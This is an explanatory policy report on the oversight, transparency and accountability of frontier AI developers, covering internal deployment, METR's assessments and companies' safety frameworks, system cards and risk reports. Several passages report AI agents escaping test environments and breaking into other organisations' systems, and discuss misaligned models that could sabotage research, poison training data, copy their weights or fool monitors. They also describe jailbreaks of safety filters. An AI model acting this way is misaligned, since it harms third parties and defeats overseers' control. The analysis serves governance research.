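# Oversight of AGI Research and Development: Transparency about Risks and Accountability of Developers

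## What AGI developers know that outsiders do not

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are trying to build it or something close to it. They run the experiments, train the models and use early versions internally before anyone else can. Governments, independent testers and the public have an interest in this work but see only part of it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that outsiders struggle to tell how fast AI progress is accelerating because most of the research takes place inside the companies.

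### What counts as AGI

People who work on AGI disagree about what would count as reaching it. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a phrase an OpenAI speaker quoted in Datadog's *Scaling AI Infrastructure at OpenAI* (2019). In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that an AI would qualify once it matched the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, as summarised in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). They based their definition on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which classifies human mental abilities. A system could meet the first definition but not the second, for instance by doing most office work well while lacking an ability that nearly every adult has, such as durable memory.

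The phrase "human-level" does little to clarify what counts as AGI. Humans differ in schooling, culture and available tools, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that there is no standard set of tasks for the comparison and no agreed way to combine abilities into an overall measure. More test results have not settled the question either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that when researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model in 2023, people largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

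*Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that many definitions of AGI also come from the companies that build the systems. It cites Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who has speculated that some models on the market already amount to a kind of AGI. A law that took effect when a company reached AGI would give that company a reason to choose a definition that suits its interests.

Rules on AI mostly avoid the term AGI and refer to frontier models. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, use that term for highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety. "Severe" is also open to argument, so a rule may add a numerical threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic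 operations. A developer can estimate that figure before training starts, and the figure doesn't depend on the developer's views on AGI. But it measures only the computation used in training, and a more efficient training method can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computation. A company that trains models at or near the most capable level is a frontier developer, whether or not it says it is building AGI.

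### From experiment to release

The work begins with experiments, in which researchers try out a change, such as a new training method or a different mix of data, and write evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do) to see whether it helped. They carry the successful changes into a large training run. The company can count all of this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, includes the number of experiments per active experimenter, which in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Outsiders know this because OpenAI chose to publish it, but they do not learn what the experiments found. Those findings give a company its algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better.

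An outsider without access to a developer's internal data may not know that the developer has begun a training run, which commits a large block of computing power to producing one model. In the first phase, pretraining, the model learns to predict vast amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it then attempts tasks and the training software rewards success. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, study its internal data for about 11 weeks, which made it clearer how much a developer's staff can see during this process. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's list of the material in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI speeds up the building of better AI.) METR saw measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power that went to each area, test scores for unreleased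 models, and forecasts of a future model's performance.

Outsiders may learn that a developer has restricted a model without knowing how its overall training changed. In August 2026 OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments after preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, within the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59%. Other models used about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total barely changed. Someone who knew only of the restriction might have thought that training as a whole had slowed.

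During a training run, the developer saves copies of the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model that staff can test, train further or use. A dangerous ability or bad habit can therefore appear well before the run ends, when only staff can notice it. Outsiders may not see finished models either. METR's study covered three unreleased Anthropic models, known to METR as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In an informal poll, employees who used the most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such polls are weak evidence of real output, but outsiders did not have even these results.

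Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models in its research and operations, including models it has not released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reserves the term for systems that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) objects that this excludes publicly available models that also do sensitive jobs inside the company, such as generating training data or evaluating other models. The wider definition suits oversight better because the danger depends on what a model can access or affect, which may be a good deal even for a publicly available model when it is used inside the company.

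The version of a model that staff use may differ from the one that customers get. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to change experimental code or launch training runs. The developer can record what such a system does, but outsiders don't find out unless the company tells them. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed that its staff used the model Claude Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development, and a chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks internal access to the model separately from its release.

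Outsiders have more sources of information about a model after its release. The developer usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Customers complain, researchers probe the model, reporters write about it and competitors compare it with their own, all without asking the developer's permission. Even then, most outsiders see only the model's answers. The company keeps the training data, the internal logs and the earlier versions to itself.

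### Why release is a late point at which to look

Inspection before sale makes sense for cars and toys because they mainly endanger the people who buy them. METR has argued that a powerful AI model can harm the public before its developer releases it. A thief can steal the weights, and an employee can misuse the model. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, may pursue goals that nobody intended; it could sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside machines, possibly even during training. Theft is the hardest of these to undo. Withdrawing a public service ends customers' misuse of it, but someone can still steal a model's weights after the company stops training it. METR still regards tests before release as probably necessary, but objects to relying on them when some of the dangers arise earlier.

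The objection is stronger now that models do much of their developers' research. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Mowshowitz quotes at length. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a composite of tests had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and attributed most of the present speed-up, with significant uncertainty, to Anthropic's use of AI in research. The estimate concerns well-specified tasks and may overstate progress on vaguer ones. Readers cannot fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

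In a November update to *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimated that agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. People still choose the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

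When progress speeds up, the same delay before a model's release leaves outsiders further behind. If Anthropic's rate of progress held at 1.9 times the old one, keeping a model internal for six months would hide progress that would have taken more than eleven months at the earlier pace. Looking only at released models can also mislead outsiders about the trend. Mowshowitz points out that someone who plotted only public models could argue that ability jumped once and the pace did not lastingly change, but the scores of the internal models rule this out.

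Developers also use internal models to help build their successors. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model could manipulate safety research, insert vulnerabilities into code or poison the next model's training data. A test at the successor's release would come too late to prevent this damage, and the testers might not know where to look for it.

OpenAI accepts much of this argument. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a set of proposals for US law, it concedes that evaluations triggered by deployment may not give governments enough insight into how capabilities develop. It proposes that a government body evaluate the most capable models before public release, and that periodic outside assessments also cover internal deployment.

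### Oversight, transparency and accountability

Transparency, oversight and accountability are distinct, and a developer can be subject to any one of them without the others, though writers on AI policy often treat them as the same thing. Transparency means that information about development and its risks is available to a stated audience, which need not be the public. Oversight means that someone with a duty or a right to examine a developer's work does so, with or without the power to intervene. Accountability means that a developer must explain itself to a body that can judge the explanation and impose consequences.

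OpenAI's September publication is a case of transparency without oversight. The company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Anyone could read the account, but OpenAI had set the goal, defined the term and taken the measurements itself, so readers had to rely on the company's word.

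Outside evaluators with access to internal data can reach different conclusions from those a developer publishes. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026, and METR later compared it with a private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. As KSL reported, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

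Government testing can provide oversight without public transparency. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave testers at the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests and answers. The testers found ways around them, including "universal jailbreaks", which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, and the companies used the results to strengthen the filters. The public could not repeat the tests, because releasing working attacks would help attackers, so it had to trust both the companies and the testers.

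METR's criticism of the August risk report shows that a shortcoming can become public without anyone having to answer for it. An outsider had examined the work and the public knew the conclusion, so there was both oversight and transparency, but METR could not order a correction or a penalty. McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions and defended the redactions in a long post on X, but he was not obliged to reply. OpenAI claims in its policy proposals that transparency "creates accountability". That seems too strong, and OpenAI separately demands enforceable consequences in the same document, which would be unnecessary if publication were enough.

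### Four questions for any mechanism

Reports to governments, outside tests, audits and protected disclosures by employees could all narrow the gap between what developers and outsiders know. They differ in what they reveal, who receives it, who verifies it and who can act on it. METR's study of Anthropic was unusually deep, but it still had mixed results on these points.

Anthropic gave METR internal test scores, data on computing power and staffing, and about 15 interviews with key employees. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it thought too sensitive to share. METR then wrote a report of about 100 pages, and the public received a redacted version. Kolt and colleagues propose making such a split between audiences deliberate. They would send details of training runs only to governments, and share information about risks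 and safeguards with governments, other developers and independent experts. Redaction need not be heavy. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

Verification is harder to judge. METR could question Anthropic's staff and compare different kinds of evidence, but Anthropic supplied the data and its researchers did some of the analysis. The redactions prevent other experts from retracing the reasoning. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports this complaint and notes that METR has access at the companies' discretion. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's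 findings depended on it, but only Anthropic could decide to slow down or change course. Mowshowitz urged Congress to subpoena the full report, which no evaluator has the power to do.

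## The argument for outside oversight

METR could study Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed to it. Most companies may keep their research to themselves, so anyone who wants a right to examine AI development has to explain why this industry should be different. The explanation has four premises:

1. Developing a frontier model can seriously harm people outside the company before the model's release.
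2. The developer has information about that harm that others lack.
3. The developer's incentives do not reliably lead it to disclose the information or act on it.
4. Outsiders who had the information could prevent or correct some of the harm.

If all four are true, outside oversight is justified as long as its drawbacks are acceptable. It would be unnecessary if developers reliably dealt with the dangers themselves, and it would have only drawbacks if outsiders could do nothing with what they learned.

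### Harm before release

Of the dangers that METR described, the best documented is now AI agents acting against their developers' wishes. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain agents in the weeks before 24 August 2026. In one of these failures, in July, OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

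Theft of a model's weights could do more damage. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A stolen model could be very useful to an attacker. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for them, in some cases for under $50 a run.

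Critics have called such harm speculative. A draft executive order leaked in November 2025 dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as a "purely speculative suspicion", according to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay by Dean Ball, who used to work on AI policy in the White House. Ball thinks that attitude was a mistake. The summer's incidents make it hard to maintain that nothing can go wrong before release, but they don't show that a catastrophe is likely. Breaking into another company's servers is serious, but far less so than a pandemic or the loss of a power grid, and the evidence for harm on that scale is still mostly forecasts. METR compares AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which governments require strong security long before deployment. That comparison supports precautions during development, but experts agree much more about what makes a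 pathogen dangerous than about what makes a model dangerous.

### What the developer knows

METR's weeks with Anthropic's internal data showed that a developer can see much that outsiders cannot. Public records do little to close this gap. Kolt and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database, which had more than 2,000 reports of harm when they wrote, covers only tangible harm from deployed systems. It does not track near misses, the kind of incident an unreleased model is most likely to produce. Governments have not been much better informed. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act left out foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots.

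Outsiders cannot learn from published training methods what a particular model did in last week's tests, or whether someone has copied its weights. Developers could therefore still hide this information even though, as Koonin (2026) stresses in *Regulating AI Development*, the main methods for building capable AI are in the open literature and researchers in almost every country are working on them.

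The developer may not know about a model's dangers either. Koonin mentions that large neural networks are opaque even to the people who build them. But the developer still controls the model, the logs and the computing power that anyone would need to find out, so the premise still holds if it is changed slightly to say that the developer has the information or the means of getting it. Oversight therefore has to involve more than demanding documents, because they will not reveal a danger that nobody at the company has looked for.

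### Why the developer may not act

A company that delays a model for safety bears the cost of the delay, while much of the harm it avoids would have fallen on other people. That cost can be high. Ball, criticising government delays in Hyperdimensional, writes that developers recoup a significant fraction of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. An extra month requested by an internal safety team would cut into the same revenue.

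Reputation, customers, liability and insurance each help somewhat to correct for this without new oversight, but they work best on harms that people can see. A company's reputation suffers only from what the public finds out. Customers can insist on a reliable product, but they have little reason to care how the company guards a model they can't buy. Liability is a stronger deterrent, and wrongful-death suits over chatbots have multiplied, as the Future of Life Institute recounts. Those suits concern released products, and the families knew that a death had occurred. Someone harmed by a stolen or escaped model might never learn where it came from. The damages from a very large disaster could also exceed everything the company owns, so the threat of having to pay them would not fully deter it. An insurer could charge careless developers more, but it would need to inspect them to set the price,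 which would make it an outside overseer too.

Companies do sometimes restrain themselves. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal tests. OpenAI's disclosures have been less consistent. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language. It also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suspects that uncertainty about what the law covers is partly to blame, but unreported incidents leave the regulator uninformed whether the cause is uncertainty or concealment.

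In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including on testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, the precaution that matters most against theft. They averaged 17% on it, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

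Wang and colleagues counted only what each company had made public, so those zeros do not show that the companies broke their promises. A company may have good reasons not to describe its security, and some of the signatories build few models of their own. The study does establish that nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments, so the public could not tell a company that quietly kept its word from one that did nothing. That is better evidence for the second premise than for the third.

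The safety frameworks in which companies set out which risks they measure and how they will respond have a similar weakness. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria. They found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or determine afterwards whether it had done it. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but companies are under little pressure to keep promises that nobody can check.

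Changes to these promises are better evidence about incentives. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. No company got an overall grade above C+ in the institute's index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several members of its grading panel share its worries. The French developer Mistral, which got an F, complained that the index penalises open models. Graders with other priorities might well have given different grades, but the finding that companies weakened or dropped their pledges doesn't depend on the grades.

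A company may refuse to pause alone in good faith, because if its rivals carried on, it could lose its position without making anyone safer. Its refusal is still what the third premise predicts. In the mechanism that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes, companies can revise voluntary commitments unilaterally, and when one lowers its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow.

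### What outsiders could do with the information

Government testers have found ways around Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, which the companies then strengthened, so outsiders can clearly help in some cases. It is less clear that governments can do this dependably. Ball reported in Hyperdimensional that nobody he knew in the Trump administration had experience of frontier AI. Senior officials had fired a new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, within days, and its other staff had reportedly been under an order to stop work for much of the period after Mythos. Computing power is another constraint. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reported a warning from Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law, who argued that only people with access to chips and tokens (the chunks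 of text a model processes, each of which costs money) can do the research needed to hold the companies accountable.

Money, hiring and legal access could fix most of these problems. Kolt and colleagues say that a government body receiving sensitive reports needs security good enough to protect them, the technical competence to understand them, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to respond impartially. They say governments will have to develop this combination as a new capability. A body without adequate security could make matters worse by leaking what it learns.

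Competent officials can still act arbitrarily, and critics saw an example in the summer of 2026. On June 2, President Trump signed an order under which the government could vet advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation was voluntary, according to Newsday (2026). Later that month, the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies at the government's request. Ball called this a de facto licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that companies had no due process. It argued that even a strict vetting law would require officials to publish their reasons and allow appeals. But after negotiations cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called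 the process "very productive", according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). His praise is somewhat reassuring, but a company that needs the government's approval for its next model has good reason not to criticize the process.

Regulators may also come to serve the companies they regulate, a problem known as capture. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* concedes that large companies often prefer binding rules because the cost of complying protects them from smaller competitors. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* addresses this by exempting start-ups. Its rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. But these thresholds would not stop a regulator from depending on the big companies for its staff and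 its understanding of the technology.

Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that legislatures struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones, but that leaving technical standards to industry lets private companies make choices about values that belong to the public. They propose regulatory markets, in which governments authorise and inspect private organisations that do the evaluating. This would bring in expertise that governments lack, but the evaluators might also be captured if they depend on the companies they evaluate for their income. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.

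### From the 2023 survey to 2026

Outside scrutiny had wide support among specialists before most governments took an interest. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports a survey of experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society, which ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 replied. They rated 50 statements about what AGI companies should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

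| What AGI companies should do | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Have third parties audit their models | 1.8 |
| Pause development on finding dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| Have third parties audit their governance | 1.3 |
| Register large training runs with a state body | 1.1 |
| Treat internal deployment like external deployment | 1.0 |
| Notify a state body before deployment | 0.9 |

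For each of the two top-rated proposals, 98% of respondents agreed somewhat or strongly. Support was weaker for proposals focused on the company than for those focused on the model, and weaker for those involving the state than for those involving private auditors. Company staff rated notifying the state 0.5 on average, compared with 1.5 among academics, but with so few respondents the difference was not statistically significant. The rating for internal deployment also matters because the case for examining models before release now depends heavily on internal deployment.

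The survey is limited because the researchers picked the experts by hand, and about half of those who replied worked at AGI companies. The statements were also abstract, which probably raised agreement, because it is easier to favour "third-party audits" than a particular auditor with a right to see particular files. The survey found a consensus within a small field about what would be good practice, but the researchers did not ask who should enforce it.

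By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both moved towards supporting mandatory outside oversight. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, explains that the company at first backed transparency laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might have missed them. He now wants mandatory third-party testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model's deployment only on those four grounds, with protections against political favouritism. Blocking deployment would not prevent a theft or an accident during testing, so the proposal also includes security requirements that apply earlier. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and calls for mandatory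 national requirements.

The US government has gone back and forth on oversight. Shortly before the June order, David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, called "unnecessary regulation" the biggest threat to American innovation (CGTN, 2026). After that summer's restrictions, six companies signed a White House accord on September 29 that provides for internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. Trump described the accord as morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies have since agreed to hire the auditor by December 31. External audits, which 98% of the experts endorsed in 2023, now have a deadline, but a company that misses it faces no legal penalty.

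### The case against regulation

Some sceptics think outside oversight is misconceived. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* argues that no regulator has the knowledge to determine what AI should become, and that politics would steadily turn limited oversight into expansive control. Amodei accepts part of the argument about knowledge, which goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare for transformative AI, but they too expect regulating it to be unusually difficult. Regulators' lack of knowledge is a reason to be wary of detailed commands, but it is also a reason to collect information. An examiner can check whether a company's model weights are secure without deciding what AI should become.

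The warning about expanding control deserves more weight, given how quickly voluntary vetting turned into something like licensing in June. But the September accord went the other way. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a light approach that relies on companies to police themselves. So far, control seems to have fluctuated more than it has steadily grown.

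In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object to a narrower set of measures. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before any harm has occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. Trying to keep dangerous AI out of circulation tends to do all three. They argue that it would delay the spread by a few months at most, because rivals and open models catch up, and that governments would then need ever stricter controls to maintain the restriction. They note that the US government once restricted encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking. They favor investing in resilience instead: better-defended hospitals and power grids, rewards for finding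 software flaws, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

This is a stronger argument against relying on bans than against outside scrutiny of developers. Defenders can prepare better if they know what is coming, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves think that evaluations before release, done well, could give defenders more time. They also say that their camp and its opponents agree on some policies, including transparency and auditing.

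Koonin reaches a similar position by considering international politics. Inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant, but they cannot tell from outside whether a computing cluster is training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather. He also argues that states will abandon restraints that put them at a military disadvantage, and that voters will not give up better cancer diagnosis for long. Koonin concludes that no country can control AI development worldwide by regulating its own companies. But he grants that domestic oversight can make those companies more transparent and accountable, which is all that the four premises require.

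### Which premises are strong

The second premise is the best supported, since even developers who publish a great deal decide for themselves what to leave out. The first is well supported for serious harm such as break-ins, but much less so for catastrophe. The third holds because it requires only that incentives be unreliable. OpenAI's pause shows that a company can act well without being forced to, but the weakened pledges are a reason for others not to count on it.

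The fourth depends on how governments design the oversight. Skilled testers with enough access can find faults that a company missed, while an understaffed agency with secret standards could delay a safe model or approve a dangerous one. The burden of oversight also depends on its design. Checking a company's security is a small burden compared with holding back a finished model, although any outside access brings some risk of leaks, and a slowdown in one country may help rivals elsewhere. The case for a right to examine development is therefore stronger than the case for a power to stop it, which needs more evidence of danger and better protection against misuse.

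## What developers publish

Much of what outsiders know about frontier models comes from documents the developers write themselves. These documents include safety frameworks, which describe a company's plans, and system cards, which each describe one model. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also published periodic risk reports, in which it assesses the danger from its models as a group.

### Safety frameworks

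By June 2026, five of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded had published a safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had none. The institute's reviewers considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8. Its table of dangerous abilities lists what Anthropic plans to do about each one and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. One entry concerns AI that automates research. Anthropic's models would cross this threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if better algorithms and more computing power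 together normally multiplied a model's effective scale by 9 each year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

A reader can compare this definition with outside evidence. The threshold of 2 falls inside the confidence interval of METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, if the two measures are comparable. But Anthropic does not specify which tests will determine whether the threshold has been reached, and explains that it cannot yet do so. A reader also cannot predict what Anthropic would do at the threshold, because it recommends that a developer at that point have security strong enough to resist the most capable states but does not promise to meet that standard if other developers do not.

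Other frameworks are unclear about who decides. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

### System cards

A developer's own staff write its system cards and choose most of the tests. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed an earlier threshold for automating AI research. It also admitted that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like, according to its log of changes to the framework (Anthropic, 2026).

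That admission is useful because it shows how uncertain the conclusion was, but a reader still cannot repeat a judgement that depends partly on the impressions of Anthropic's staff. Test scores can also mislead, even though they look more objective, because a model may score well on questions that were in its training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it studied adequately disclosed how far a model's training data overlapped with its tests.

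### Risk reports

Companies publish system cards when they release models, so the cards can miss what a company does between releases. Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers Anthropic's public models and any internal models that Anthropic thinks pose significantly greater risks than those it has already reported on. Staff experts draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the framework approve it. Anthropic may redact trade secrets or dangerous details from the public version, but promises to mark each redaction.

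The August 2026 report disclosed a safeguard failure that outsiders could hardly have discovered. For eleven months, the filters that stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging, so nobody reviewed the traffic.

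Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high-risk. Nearly all came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic nevertheless raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and warned that similar undiscovered problems were now more likely.

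Readers also learned about Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic would keep internal, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Model 2 had not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests, so readers had less information about it than they would have for a released model.

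The 186-page report still left out important evidence. Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a draft with internal messages, documents and code. The model's review objected that Anthropic had entirely redacted one of the most informative incidents about alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developer intends), and suggested publishing an abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. Mowshowitz welcomed the report and thought it revealed more than Anthropic had to, but he found several of its arguments about misalignment hard to evaluate from outside. The report came out on August 14 and covered the position on July 15.

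Anthropic's framework requires an outside review of a report only if the report covers models past the automated-research threshold and omits so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. A body of trustees can also request a review, but according to The Next Web, the trustees had not done so for the August report. METR later reviewed that report's section on automated research.

### What companies could disclose about internal use

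These documents contain only scattered information about how companies use their own models. To fill this gap, Charnock and colleagues proposed a standard set of questions in four categories. They also considered why a company might not want to answer them publicly.

| Category | Sample questions | Risk of disclosure | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models score on tests of AI research? How do their abilities differ from those of public models? | Rivals learn about research plans and speed up their own work | Delay publication or give only summaries |
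| Usage | What tasks do the models perform? How long do they work without human steering? | Rivals learn about workflows; the company attracts criticism | Describe uses broadly in public and give details to trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | How does the company monitor the models? Has it tested whether they can fool the monitors? | Attackers or misaligned models learn how to evade safeguards | Redact public documents and share full ones securely |
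| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid? Who has access? | Weak practices damage its reputation, so it may avoid looking for them | Publish summaries and keep some reviews confidential |

One item in the capabilities category is the share of a company's internal inference (running trained models) that goes to internally deployed models. The company would average this share over the month before publication. The share matters because a model can often do more with more computing power, and a growing share may indicate that AI is taking over more of the research.

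The company could measure the share in arithmetic operations, processor-hours or tokens, and the choice could greatly change the result. Suppose an unreleased model handles 20% of a company's tokens but needs four times as many operations per token as the public models. Its share is 20% by tokens but 50% by operations, because its 20 tokens in every 100 take as many operations as the other 80. Unless everyone uses the same unit, a company can pick the figure it prefers.

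Charnock and colleagues' definition of internal deployment also needs work. It includes some public models, yet they explain this item as a comparison between internal and public ones. A company that used a public model for most of its research could report a very high share or a very low one, depending on whether it followed the definition or the explanation. Reporting unreleased models separately would fix this.

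Rivals could also infer from a sudden rise that a company had a powerful new model, and put more computing power into their own research in response. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a normalised figure or a broad summary in such cases, and giving the exact numbers to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. For example, a company might set January's share at 100 and report 130 for April, so that the public would see the rise but not the share itself.

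Charnock and colleagues would first ask for four other items: the behaviours a company monitors and how it would respond to them, the gap in ability between internal and public models, the safeguards on internal models, and the proportion of changes to the training process that human experts review. The last seems especially valuable, because an unreviewed error or act of sabotage could affect the next model. Charnock and colleagues want a new report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. They acknowledge that outsiders without access to the models would struggle to verify the answers.

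### How much companies disclose

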